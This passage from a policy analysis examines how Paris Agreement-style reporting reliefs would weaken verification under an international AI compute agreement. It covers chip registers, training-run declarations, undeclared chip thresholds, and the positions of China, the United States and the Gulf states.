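Electricity data have a similar weakness. The 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which would be conspicuous on most grids. A 10 MW load has many other possible explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily day and night. Even at a known AI data centre, total electricity use does not reliably show whether it is training a model, or which one.

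Analysts can learn more from chip sales about who owns chips than about where they are. According to Epoch AI, a research group cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only about 3 million (15%). They had looked only for large sites they could confirm from public sources, so a government could probably find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A register with addresses would therefore supply information that outsiders lack.

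Whether outside observation is good enough depends on the size of the training runs that states want to detect. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three of the proposed limits at the speed assumed above.

| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
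| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites could do much of the verification, because a cluster too small for them to detect would need years to reach it. They would not be enough for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month. Deliberate concealment makes clusters of every size harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also expect that states would have to lower any limit over time, as better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less computation. As the limit fell, outside observation would become less useful and states would depend more on declarations.

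### Less evidence than emissions leave

Greenhouse gases cross borders, so instruments abroad can measure them, but a training run releases nothing that identifies it. It uses electricity and gives off heat like all computing, and it produces a file that takes up little space. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing, so methods that need no cooperation are of limited use for checking it.

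Evidence of a training run also disappears faster than evidence of emissions. Researchers can still use old energy statistics, but when a training run ends, the chips move on to other work, and the best evidence of what they did is usually in the developer's own records. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but Baker and colleagues point out that these tests would miss models that a state or company keeps to itself.

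A small omission can also matter more for AI than for climate. If a country's inventory leaves out 1% of its emissions, the omitted gas does roughly 1% of the harm caused by the country's emissions. But 1% of a country's chips, left undeclared, may be enough to train a powerful model that other governments know nothing about. An AI agreement therefore needs more complete declarations than a climate agreement does, although outsiders have fewer ways to check them.

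### The secrecy objection

Governments would probably object that declarations and inspections reveal too much. Harack and colleagues call this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A company's code, training data and model weights are among its most valuable secrets, and a military or intelligence agency may also want to hide what it uses AI for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. The other side could also build hidden functions for spying or sabotage into monitoring devices.

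The objection is weaker for chip counts than for training runs. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, which includes the models themselves. They accept that an enemy could use a register of data centres to choose military targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar risk.

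The usual way to protect more sensitive information is to let inspectors run a test without giving them the material. With confidential computing, each side supplies encrypted data, and the chip uses it only in a program that both sides have examined. The program may return only "pass" or "fail", which leaves little room for a leak. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could review code and data at the training facility but could not take any storage devices away. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden functions in the monitoring devices by having both sides agree on simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of the devices.

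These protections are promising but not yet strong enough for use between rival powers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it unlikely that confidential computing on today's chips could withstand every attack by a state. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the chip-security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD in 2024. A government could therefore reasonably refuse to let a rival test its best model this way today.

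A country would have a weaker case for withholding the number and location of its civilian chips, since inspectors can count them without seeing any code or model. Military and intelligence sites are harder because even their existence may be secret. Harack and colleagues design their proposals on the assumption that future treaties might have to cover military and intelligence uses, but both sides still have to come to trust the hardware those proposals rely on.

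## The Paris reliefs applied to an AI reporting duty

Suppose governments signed an agreement with only two reporting duties. Each state would declare all its AI chips, by type and location, and every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Suppose also that the agreement copied the Paris timetable and let states with limited capacity use the Paris reliefs.

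The calculations use the same "standard chip" as before, with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which the operator achieves 40%. The peak speed is close to that of an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training. One standard chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so roughly 3,200 of them would reach the threshold in that time. In Chinese statistics, one PFLOPS (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) equals one standard chip, and one EFLOPS equals a thousand.

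The results are upper limits because they assume that one owner could run all the chips as a single cluster. In practice, many owners hold the chips, and some chips work poorly together.

### The age of the data

Under the ordinary Paris rule, the newest AI data would be up to four years old by the time of the next report, as with emissions data. With the relief, it would be up to five years old.

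Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, four-year-old data describe training runs 5⁴ = 625 times smaller than today's, and five-year-old data describe runs 5⁵ = 3,125 times smaller.

The chip stock grows more slowly. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur that China's AI computing power will grow by about 50% a year from 2025 to 2030. The table shows how many times larger the current figure would be than the latest declared one. The last column assumes emissions grow by 3% a year.

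| Age of newest data | When this applies | Training runs | China's chip stock | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quarterly register, just before an update | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 2 years | Ordinary Paris rule, on filing | 25 | 2.3 | 1.06 |
| 3 years | Paris relief, on filing | 125 | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| 4 years | Ordinary Paris rule, before the next report | 625 | 5.1 | 1.13 |
| 5 years | Paris relief, before the next report | 3,125 | 7.7 | 1.16 |

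A five-year-old emissions inventory is still a useful guide to a country's emissions, but a five-year-old list of training runs would be useful only as a historical record. China's carbon dioxide emissions, for example, grew by only 14% from 2020 to 2025, even on the higher of the two official series.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that represents the current frontier, the trend puts the largest runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier and about 4 × 10²⁴ three years earlier. A report filed under the ordinary rule would therefore include a few runs just above the threshold, while one filed with the relief might include none, because no run in the latest year it covers was large enough. The report filed with the relief would be complete under the rules but would reveal nothing about current models.

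These numbers are sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch's 90% interval for annual growth is four to six times, so the factor for four-year-old data lies between 256 and 1,296, and for five-year-old data between 1,024 and 7,776. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects developers to have little economic reason to train for more than about nine months. On current trends, training runs would reach that length around 2027. Even if growth halved to 2.5 times a year, the factors would be 39 and 98.

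The two-year interval is a problem however short the lag is. A developer could start and finish two nine-month training runs between reports. With 100,000 standard chips, a run the size of Grok 4's would take only about 145 days.

A declaration of chips can go out of date quickly, as official Chinese figures show. People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* puts the country's intelligent computing power at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025. It had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, according to *算力互聯網大會武漢開幕 聚焦中國算力產業高速增長* (2026) from 世界新聞網 (World Journal). A declaration 15 months old would have shown less than a third of the current stock.

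The ordinary Paris timetable is already far too slow for AI, and the relief adds another year. Data that old could still help other governments prove a violation that came to light later, but it could not help them prevent it.

### The insignificance threshold

For a state with 2 million standard chips, the relaxed Paris limit of 0.2% on all omissions together would be 4,000 chips. Over 90 days they could perform:

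4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is enough for an undeclared training run above the threshold. The ordinary limit of 0.1%, or 2,000 chips, would allow only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same period, so an undeclared run of this length could pass the threshold only with the relief. The relief matters less if the developer can wait, because 2,000 chips would reach the threshold in 145 days.

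Two million is an assumption, but it is close to one estimate for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into the country through 2025. That is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The estimate for smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a higher estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI companies need and also came to about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers beforehand, but both estimates rest on large assumptions and could be wrong in the same direction.

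The next table repeats the calculation for different stocks. The lowest comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. The world total is about 20 million H100 equivalents, so this share is about 1 million. The highest is the Chinese industry ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, as reported in Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026).

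| Stock of standard chips | 0.2% of the stock | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Epoch AI, legal purchases only) | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| 1.8 million (ChinaTalk, low) | 3,600 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 80 |
| 2 million (assumed above) | 4,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 72 |
| 2.59 million (official, September 2026) | 5,200 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 56 |
| 2.8 million (ChinaTalk, median) | 5,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 52 |
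| 4.8 million (ChinaTalk, high) | 9,600 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 30 |
| 9.8 million (official target for 2030) | 19,600 | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 |

The conclusion holds for every estimate except the lowest, where the hidden chips need only about two more months. For a 90-day run, the break-even stock is about 1.6 million chips under the relaxed limit and 3.2 million under the ordinary one.

A percentage limit lets the states with the most chips omit the most. Epoch estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100 equivalents. If the United States had to declare all of these, even the ordinary limit of 0.1% would let it omit 14,000 H100 equivalents, enough for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. To close this gap, drafters would have to tighten the ordinary limit for every state, not only refuse the relief.

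A limit of 0.1% for each site, like the relaxed Paris limit for each source, would force a state with China's official stock to split its 5,200 undeclared chips between at least two places. The split would hardly prevent a joint training run, and it might make the chips easier to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s has 170 MW of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the 5,200 chips would draw about 11 MW together, just above the size at which satellite images have reliably revealed data centres. Two sites would draw less than 6 MW each.

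### Chips bought before the starting date

The closest AI equivalent of skipping the early years of an inventory would be a register that starts on a chosen date and lists only the chips a state acquires after that date.

A country can leave 1995 out of its emissions inventory and still report this year's emissions correctly, because coal burned in 1995 adds nothing to them. But a chip bought before the starting date may still be running, so leaving out earlier purchases could undercount the chips in use. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's data-centre chips at three to six years.

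If China's register had begun on 1 July 2025, it would have omitted the existing stock of 788 EFLOPS. That stock was 30% of the official total by September 2026, assuming none of the chips had been retired. At most, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, five times as much as training Grok 4 took. Their share of the total would fall to 8% if China reached its 2030 target, but the chips that still worked would be no slower.

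A later starting date would leave more unreported. China had 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 2.4 million six months later, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). A register covering only capacity added from 1 January 2026 would have listed about a third of the stock by midyear.

The missing baseline would also weaken checks on the chips that the state had to declare. If inspectors found an unlisted chip, its owner could claim to have bought it before the starting date. Manufacturing records might settle the claim, and a chip model released after that date could not be exempt, but inspectors would have to prove the date for each chip. A late starting date would also remove the first step in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is to locate all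 chips at an initial point in time.

Training runs raise a similar difficulty because a developer can keep a model from before the starting date and train it further. Other governments would need to know about old models to understand what a later, smaller run could produce.

### An omitted chip type

A state might leave one type of AI chip out of its register because no agency tracks it, just as China left nitrogen trifluoride out of its inventory for lack of statistics.

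Some owners hold mostly one type of chip. Epoch estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and that TPUs, which Google designs for itself, account for almost 4 million of that total. A register that covered only Nvidia's chips would miss nearly four-fifths of Google's compute.

In China, even an obscure manufacturer can matter. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates of sales of domestic chips.

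| Omitted chips | H100 equivalents | Share of 2.8 million | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | 701,000 | 25% | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Alibaba T-Head | 70,500 | 2.5% | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| MetaX | 6,075 | 0.2% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Biren | 2,304 | 0.08% | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |

All of Biren's chips together would need about 126 days to reach the threshold. They probably couldn't do it in practice, because they belong to various customers and may not achieve their advertised speed. ChinaTalk has similar doubts about the speed of Chinese chips generally, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. But the margin for the larger types is so wide that reducing their assumed speed by 40% or more changes little.

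A state would have the most reason to omit smuggled chips, because declaring them would mean admitting how it got them. ChinaTalk's median estimate for these chips is 452,000 H100 equivalents, enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so it is unclear how many could work in a large cluster.

Chips rented abroad could fall outside the register even if no country were given reporting relief. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100 equivalents in other countries, though it doubts that they could use them for large-scale training. The host country would have to report these chips if the agreement made each state declare the chips on its territory. But if each state had to count only the chips its own companies owned, both the host and the user's country might leave them out.

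A condition like the Paris one on previously reported gases would stop a state from withdrawing a chip type from its register. It would not cover new types, which can become important within months. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. An exemption that covered little compute in the spring could cover a large amount by the autumn.

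Exempting a type of chip from reporting would also influence what a state buys, because a state that wanted to train a model in secret could buy the exempt chip. Factories, by contrast, do not switch to nitrogen trifluoride just because a government leaves it out of its emissions inventory.

### Rougher estimates for minor chip types

The 85% rule for key categories does less damage, because the smaller sources stay in the inventory as rougher estimates. For chips, the equivalent would be to count the main types exactly and estimate the rest, for instance from sales figures.

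ChinaTalk's estimates for domestic chips, which total about 904,000 H100 equivalents, show the effect. The five largest manufacturers by computing power are needed to reach 95% of the total: Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Huawei and T-Head alone account for just over 85%. With the relief, the state would no longer have to count the other three manufacturers' chips, about 96,000 H100 equivalents.

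If the estimate for those three were 20% too low, about 19,000 chips would be missing from the total, enough for 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. An error of just over 3% would be enough to hide a run above the threshold. Other governments would still know that the state had these chips and roughly how many, so they could ask for a count, which they could not do for a type they did not know about.

Estimates of this kind are useful only if the state also reports the type of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports IDC's figure of about 4 million AI processors shipped in China in 2025. This one-year total is larger than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute available to China, because many of the chips are weak. For example, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold there have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s, whereas 1.5 million of the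 newer B200s would match about 3.75 million H100s.

### Quality control and projections

If a state compiled a chip register without a written quality-control plan, the effect would depend on how well its agencies agreed, and China's agencies do not always agree.

Lin and Zhang (2026) reported in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* that the industry ministry gave a national total of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026. The state's data institute gave 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, for the same date. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the two bodies may count different facilities. The difference is equivalent to 215,000 standard chips, almost fifty times the 0.2% allowance. In 90 days, that many chips could perform more FLOP than training Grok 4 required.

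The figures for June 2025 are much closer. The ministry gave 788 EFLOPS, while a state research academy gave 782, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026). A difference of less than 1% would be excellent in an emissions inventory, and China's own inventory has an uncertainty of about 4%. But here the difference equals 6,000 chips, which is still enough for a run above the threshold.

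This shows why a register would need written definitions and a named agency to reconcile the totals, though it is not evidence that China is hiding chips. Without them, a state that had hidden 6,000 chips could explain the gap as a difference in method, and other governments would find it hard to prove otherwise. A state also has less excuse for uncertainty here than in climate reporting, because it can count chips but must estimate most emissions.

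The relief for projections would weaken verification very little. China already publishes a target for its computing power in 2030, and IDC and Inspur forecast a similar level, 10,524 EFLOPS. Such forecasts are also poor evidence. The same companies expected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, and the official figure had already passed that by the end of September, though the definitions may differ. Outsiders can also make their own projections from construction work, since Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

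Unlike a forecast, advance notice of a particular training run lets other governments act before a model exists. If the drafters copied the Paris relief carelessly and exempted "information on future activities", a state could withhold this notice along with its forecasts.

### Which reliefs do the most harm

The reliefs are ranked below by how much compute each would leave other states unable to account for, and for how long. Each is compared with the ordinary Paris rule, using China's figures.

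| Rank | Relief | Additional loss | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late starting date | 788,000 to 1.6 million chips, depending on the date | Three to six years, until the chips wear out |
| 2 | Omitted chip type | About 2,300 to 700,000 chips | As long as the exemption lasts |
| 3 | One more year of lag | Latest declaration covers 13% of the current stock instead of 20% | Until the next report |
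| 4 | Higher insignificance threshold | About 2,600 more chips, 5,200 in all | As long as the exemption lasts |
| 5 | No quality-control plan | No chips directly, but gaps of 6,000 to 215,000 become harder to interpret | Until the agencies agree on a method |
| 6 | 85% rule | Exact counts for about 96,000 chips | Until inspectors count them |
| 7 | No projections | Almost nothing | Not applicable |

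A late starting date does the most harm at first, when nearly every chip in the country predates the register, and less as owners replace their hardware. A type of hardware left out of the register may start small and grow, particularly if the state buys more of it because it is exempt. Under an agreement meant to last for decades, the omitted type would probably do more harm than the late start.

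The extra year of lag ranks third only because the Paris timetable is already so slow. If the agreement required quarterly reports, current runs would be at most about 1.5 times as large as declared ones. An extra year would raise that ratio to 7.5, making this relief one of the most harmful.

The order of fourth and fifth place is also debatable. A lack of quality control could obscure far more chips than the insignificance threshold could. But a lack of quality control doesn't permit a state to omit anything, so an undeclared data centre would still be a violation if someone found it. Under the insignificance threshold, the state could legally refuse to answer questions about several thousand chips.

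The ranking leaves out the Paris relief that lets a country choose to be reviewed without a visit. Applied to AI, it would probably do more harm than any relief in the table, because inspectors would have to accept the register without counting the chips, and most methods of counting them remotely are not ready.

### Where the comparison with emissions fails

Percentage limits suit emissions because the harm depends on the total tonnes emitted. They suit chips less well because the harm also depends on whether an owner links the chips together. Five thousand chips scattered among universities may do nothing that worries other governments, while the same number in one cluster could train a model above the threshold. The harm then depends on what that model can do, which has no fixed relation to the share of the country's chips used to train it.

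This argument depends on 10²⁵ FLOP being the right threshold, and one could object that a run of that size is no longer important, since it is one-fiftieth the size of Grok 4's. If governments cared only about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the 5,200 chips that China could omit would need about 18 months to complete one, twice the length that Epoch considers sensible. At 10²⁷ FLOP they would need 15 years, and the insignificance threshold would be nearly harmless. It would also be nearly harmless in an agreement that aimed only to show how the world's compute is distributed among states, because only totals would matter and a missing 0.2% is trivial.

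The objection is sound for today's largest models but less so for an agreement that has to last. Governments may have to lower the threshold as training methods improve, while a 0.2% limit lets a state omit more chips every year as its national stock grows. A fixed limit would prevent that increase. To keep undeclared chips from reaching 10²⁵ FLOP even in a nine-month run, it could be no higher than about 1,070 standard chips, whether the state owned 2 million or 20 million.

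## Whether a frontier AI power could claim reporting relief

A limit of about 1,070 undeclared chips would work only if states could not get an exemption. A frontier AI power that wanted one could argue that it lacks the capacity to report, that developing countries should owe less, or that disclosure would harm its security. No government is known to have made any of these arguments about declaring chips or training runs. We have to infer how governments would use them from their conduct in climate and trade talks and from the US–China meetings of 2026.

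### Capacity, development and security

A state that pleads lack of capacity is claiming that it is willing to report but lacks the staff, records or legal powers to do so. The Paris rulebook accepts this reason only from developing countries. In principle the relief is temporary, because agencies can hire people and build databases.

The development argument for reporting relief rests on the category a country belongs to, regardless of how good its statistical office is. Since the Paris Agreement, only the least developed countries and small island states have had lighter reporting obligations on this ground alone.

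A state that cites security as a reason not to report admits that it could report but fears how a rival would use the information. The Paris Agreement does not excuse states from reporting on this ground, but it lets them keep the details confidential. In an AI agreement, a state might similarly include its military chips in a national total without disclosing their location. Other governments could then calculate the country's maximum computing capacity, but their inspectors would not know where to find the military chips.

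A government may also claim relief for a reason other than the one it gives. If an AI agreement copied the Paris clause, lack of capacity would be the only accepted ground, and no outsider could examine the claim. A state that wanted to hide a military data centre could then say, perhaps truthfully, that no civilian agency keeps records of such sites.

### Why security would matter most

China and the United States both have reasons to withhold a list of their AI chips. Such a list would be far more useful to a rival's military than figures for methane released by coal mines, which have little military use.

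China's reasons start with American export controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. A Chinese register with serial numbers would help American officials trace smuggled chips to the people who sold them. It would also show how quickly Huawei and other domestic makers were replacing Nvidia, which would help those officials see where tighter controls would hurt most. China could sincerely say that declaring its chips in this way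 would help a rival damage its economy.

The United States would be claiming relief to protect its lead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Donald Trump does not want to share the American technological advantage with China. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the United States declared every large training run with its dates and number of chips, China would learn how much compute each American advance took.

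Neither argument depends on being a developing country, so any state could use them. A capacity claim should become weaker as a country gets richer and better organised, but a security claim becomes stronger as its AI programme grows. Training courses and grants do nothing to remove a security claim. A duty to estimate "time frames for improvement" would make little sense for a state that wants to keep its secrets for as long as it has a rival.

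Outsiders would struggle to test the claim, because a government might have to reveal what a site does to prove that revealing its location was dangerous. Techniques for checking a fact without seeing the underlying material are not yet good enough to solve this problem.

In November 2026 the two governments reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither had publicly explained how anybody would monitor compliance. The understanding was only days old, so they may still do so. But the lack of an explanation fits Harack and colleagues' expectation that detailed rules on AI in sensitive areas such as weapons will face severe political obstacles, even where verification of data centres looks achievable.

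### China's capacity to report on AI

China could argue that it lacks the capacity to report fully on its AI, because a country can have excellent engineers without having a complete list of who owns which chips. China's chips are spread across internet companies, telecoms operators, local governments, universities and firms that rent out computing power. Some owners acquired their chips illegally and will not voluntarily disclose this. The official totals for June 2026 also differ from one another.

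The task shrinks considerably if the aim is to find clusters that could train a large model. About 3,200 standard chips are needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If China has 2.8 million, then

2,800,000 ÷ 3,200 = 875

China could therefore have at most 875 clusters of that size, even if every chip in the country were in one. The real number must be much lower, because some clusters are far larger and many chips are in smaller ones. China already monitors 2,257 large emitters for its carbon market, so it should be able to list fewer than 900 computing clusters, although registering every chip would be harder.

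China also has an administrative system for AI companies. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), Chinese rules give generative AI providers oversight duties like those that internet and social media companies already had. Article 24 of the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms requires a company to file information within ten working days of launching a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply the same filing duty to chatbots and similar services, and allow regulators to demand an explanation of the training data. The table compares these sources with what an AI agreement would require.

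| Chinese source | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Provider, form of service, field of use, type of algorithm, self-assessment | Chips used, FLOP, and notice before training |
| Oversight of generative AI | On request, the source, size and type of training data, and how the algorithm works | Models that nobody has offered to the public in China |
| Published computing-power statistics | National totals | Owner, location and type of each group of chips |

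The filing system has gaps because it was designed to control the content that services provide to the public. A company can train a model and use it internally without ever filing anything. Even when a company offers a service to the public, it files after the training run that other governments would want to know about.

The computing-power statistics are closer to what a register would need. The ministry could hardly calculate a national total without some figures from regions or operators, so more detailed records probably exist. Whether those records list individual sites is unconfirmed.

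A claim of limited capacity would be weakest for training runs. Developers know how many chips they use and for how long, because they have to schedule and pay for them. The government would need to legally require developers to report this information and set up an office to receive it. The United States created a reporting requirement by executive order in October 2023, covering training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 standard chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

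That episode makes it harder for the United States to complain about gaps in Chinese records. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would probably need similar systems for training runs. A gap in American records would result from a policy choice, and a gap in Chinese records might too, since China has shown that it can make AI companies file information.

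China could reasonably ask for a year or two to compile a complete chip register. It would have a poor case for leaving out its largest clusters or training runs, and almost no case for an open-ended exemption.

### The Gulf states and other hosts of data centres

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are outside Annex I, the old list of developed countries, and count as developing in climate talks. All three are rich, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres. In May 2025 a group that included OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with a first stage of 200 megawatts.

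An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, by the estimate used earlier, so 200 megawatts would power roughly 150,000 of them. Together they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days. A country that has never trained a leading model could therefore host enough computing power to matter greatly to an AI agreement.

The Gulf states have a weaker case than China for claiming relief on grounds of limited capacity. They have few large sites, companies close to the government own or operate many of them, and they import the most advanced chips. The United States began requiring licences for exports of such chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2023, so licensed purchases leave records on both sides.

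A Gulf government would have more difficulty reporting what the chips were doing, because the customer might be a foreign company that does not tell the data center's owner. The government could then more honestly cite commercial secrecy than lack of capacity as its reason for not reporting. The agreement could deal with this by requiring the customer's home country to declare the training run and the host country to declare the data center.

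On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries this out, Gulf states would have to rely more on their own companies or other foreign partners, possibly Chinese ones. They would then control more of the information themselves and have less reason to say they could not obtain it.

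South Korea and Singapore are also outside Annex I, and their statistical agencies are skilled. India has greater administrative difficulties, but it too cannot have many of the largest clusters, and each needs a conspicuous supply of power. An AI agreement that offered relief to "developing countries" without defining the term would let all of these states apply for it.

### What China has asked for in AI and trade

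China's public proposals on AI ask for help and influence for developing countries. No known text among them asks for lighter reporting duties.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Foreign Ministry issued in October 2023, calls AI governance "a common task faced by all countries" and asks for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, and for assistance to developing ones. The demand for equal rules is probably aimed more at American limits on technology than at reporting. Still, China would find it awkward to cite the initiative in support of unequal duties.

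Later texts continue in this direction. In July 2024, China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on help with building AI capacity. China's July 2025 action plan favours rules that vary by level of risk rather than by type of country. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, divides responsibilities among participants in AI and proposes a system centred on the UN.

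Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that in September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance. If negotiations moved to the UN, China would be among many governments used to asking for differentiated duties. It could support a general clause on reporting relief on behalf of its partners and later use the clause itself. This is speculation about tactics, but China benefited from such a clause in the climate talks.

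In trade talks, by contrast, Premier Li Qiang announced in September 2025 that China would seek no new "special and differential treatment" in current or future World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations. The phrase refers to lighter obligations and longer deadlines for developing members. China added that it remained a developing country.

The announcement shows that China can give up relief while keeping its developing-country status. An American negotiator could ask it to do the same for AI. But the promise covers only new WTO agreements, and China did not extend it to climate reporting. Seven months later, it was still defending the gaps in its climate report to other governments. China has treated each negotiation separately, and would probably treat AI separately too.

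### Differentiated responsibilities applied to AI

China could make a more respectable case for reporting relief by citing the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities than by pleading weak statistics. Some proposals for AI governance already borrow from climate institutions. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global AI hub modelled on a UN climate technology centre. The hub would build skills, transfer technology and coordinate assistance to developing countries, but it would not reduce what they report.

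*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, goes further by proposing the same type of treaty as the UNFCCC. A framework convention usually sets general commitments and leaves detailed ones to later agreements, so governments could join before settling whether some should report less. It is unconfirmed whether any academic proposal has worked out how the principle would apply to declarations of compute.

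Under the principle in climate law, countries that contributed more to the problem, and countries with greater means, should do more to solve it. Both criteria would increase China's duties if applied to frontier AI. The risks that an agreement would address come mainly from states that train the most capable models, and those states also have the most money and expertise. A country with no large clusters would have little to declare even without reporting relief.

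China could answer that the United States should have much greater obligations. American companies own several times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and income per person is much lower in China. These are fair grounds for asking the United States to pay more towards verification. They are weaker grounds for different reporting rules, because if every large cluster must be listed, a country with fewer of them already has less to report.

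### The likely American response

The United States objected to treating China as a developing country before it began to worry about AI. In March 2023 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for a bill that would have directed American diplomats to oppose that status for China in international organisations, though the bill did not become law. A president who negotiated an AI agreement with special relief for China would face a hostile Congress.

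The United States and China began official talks on AI under the Trump administration in September 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported the plan in July. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that the first dialogue had just taken place, while Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

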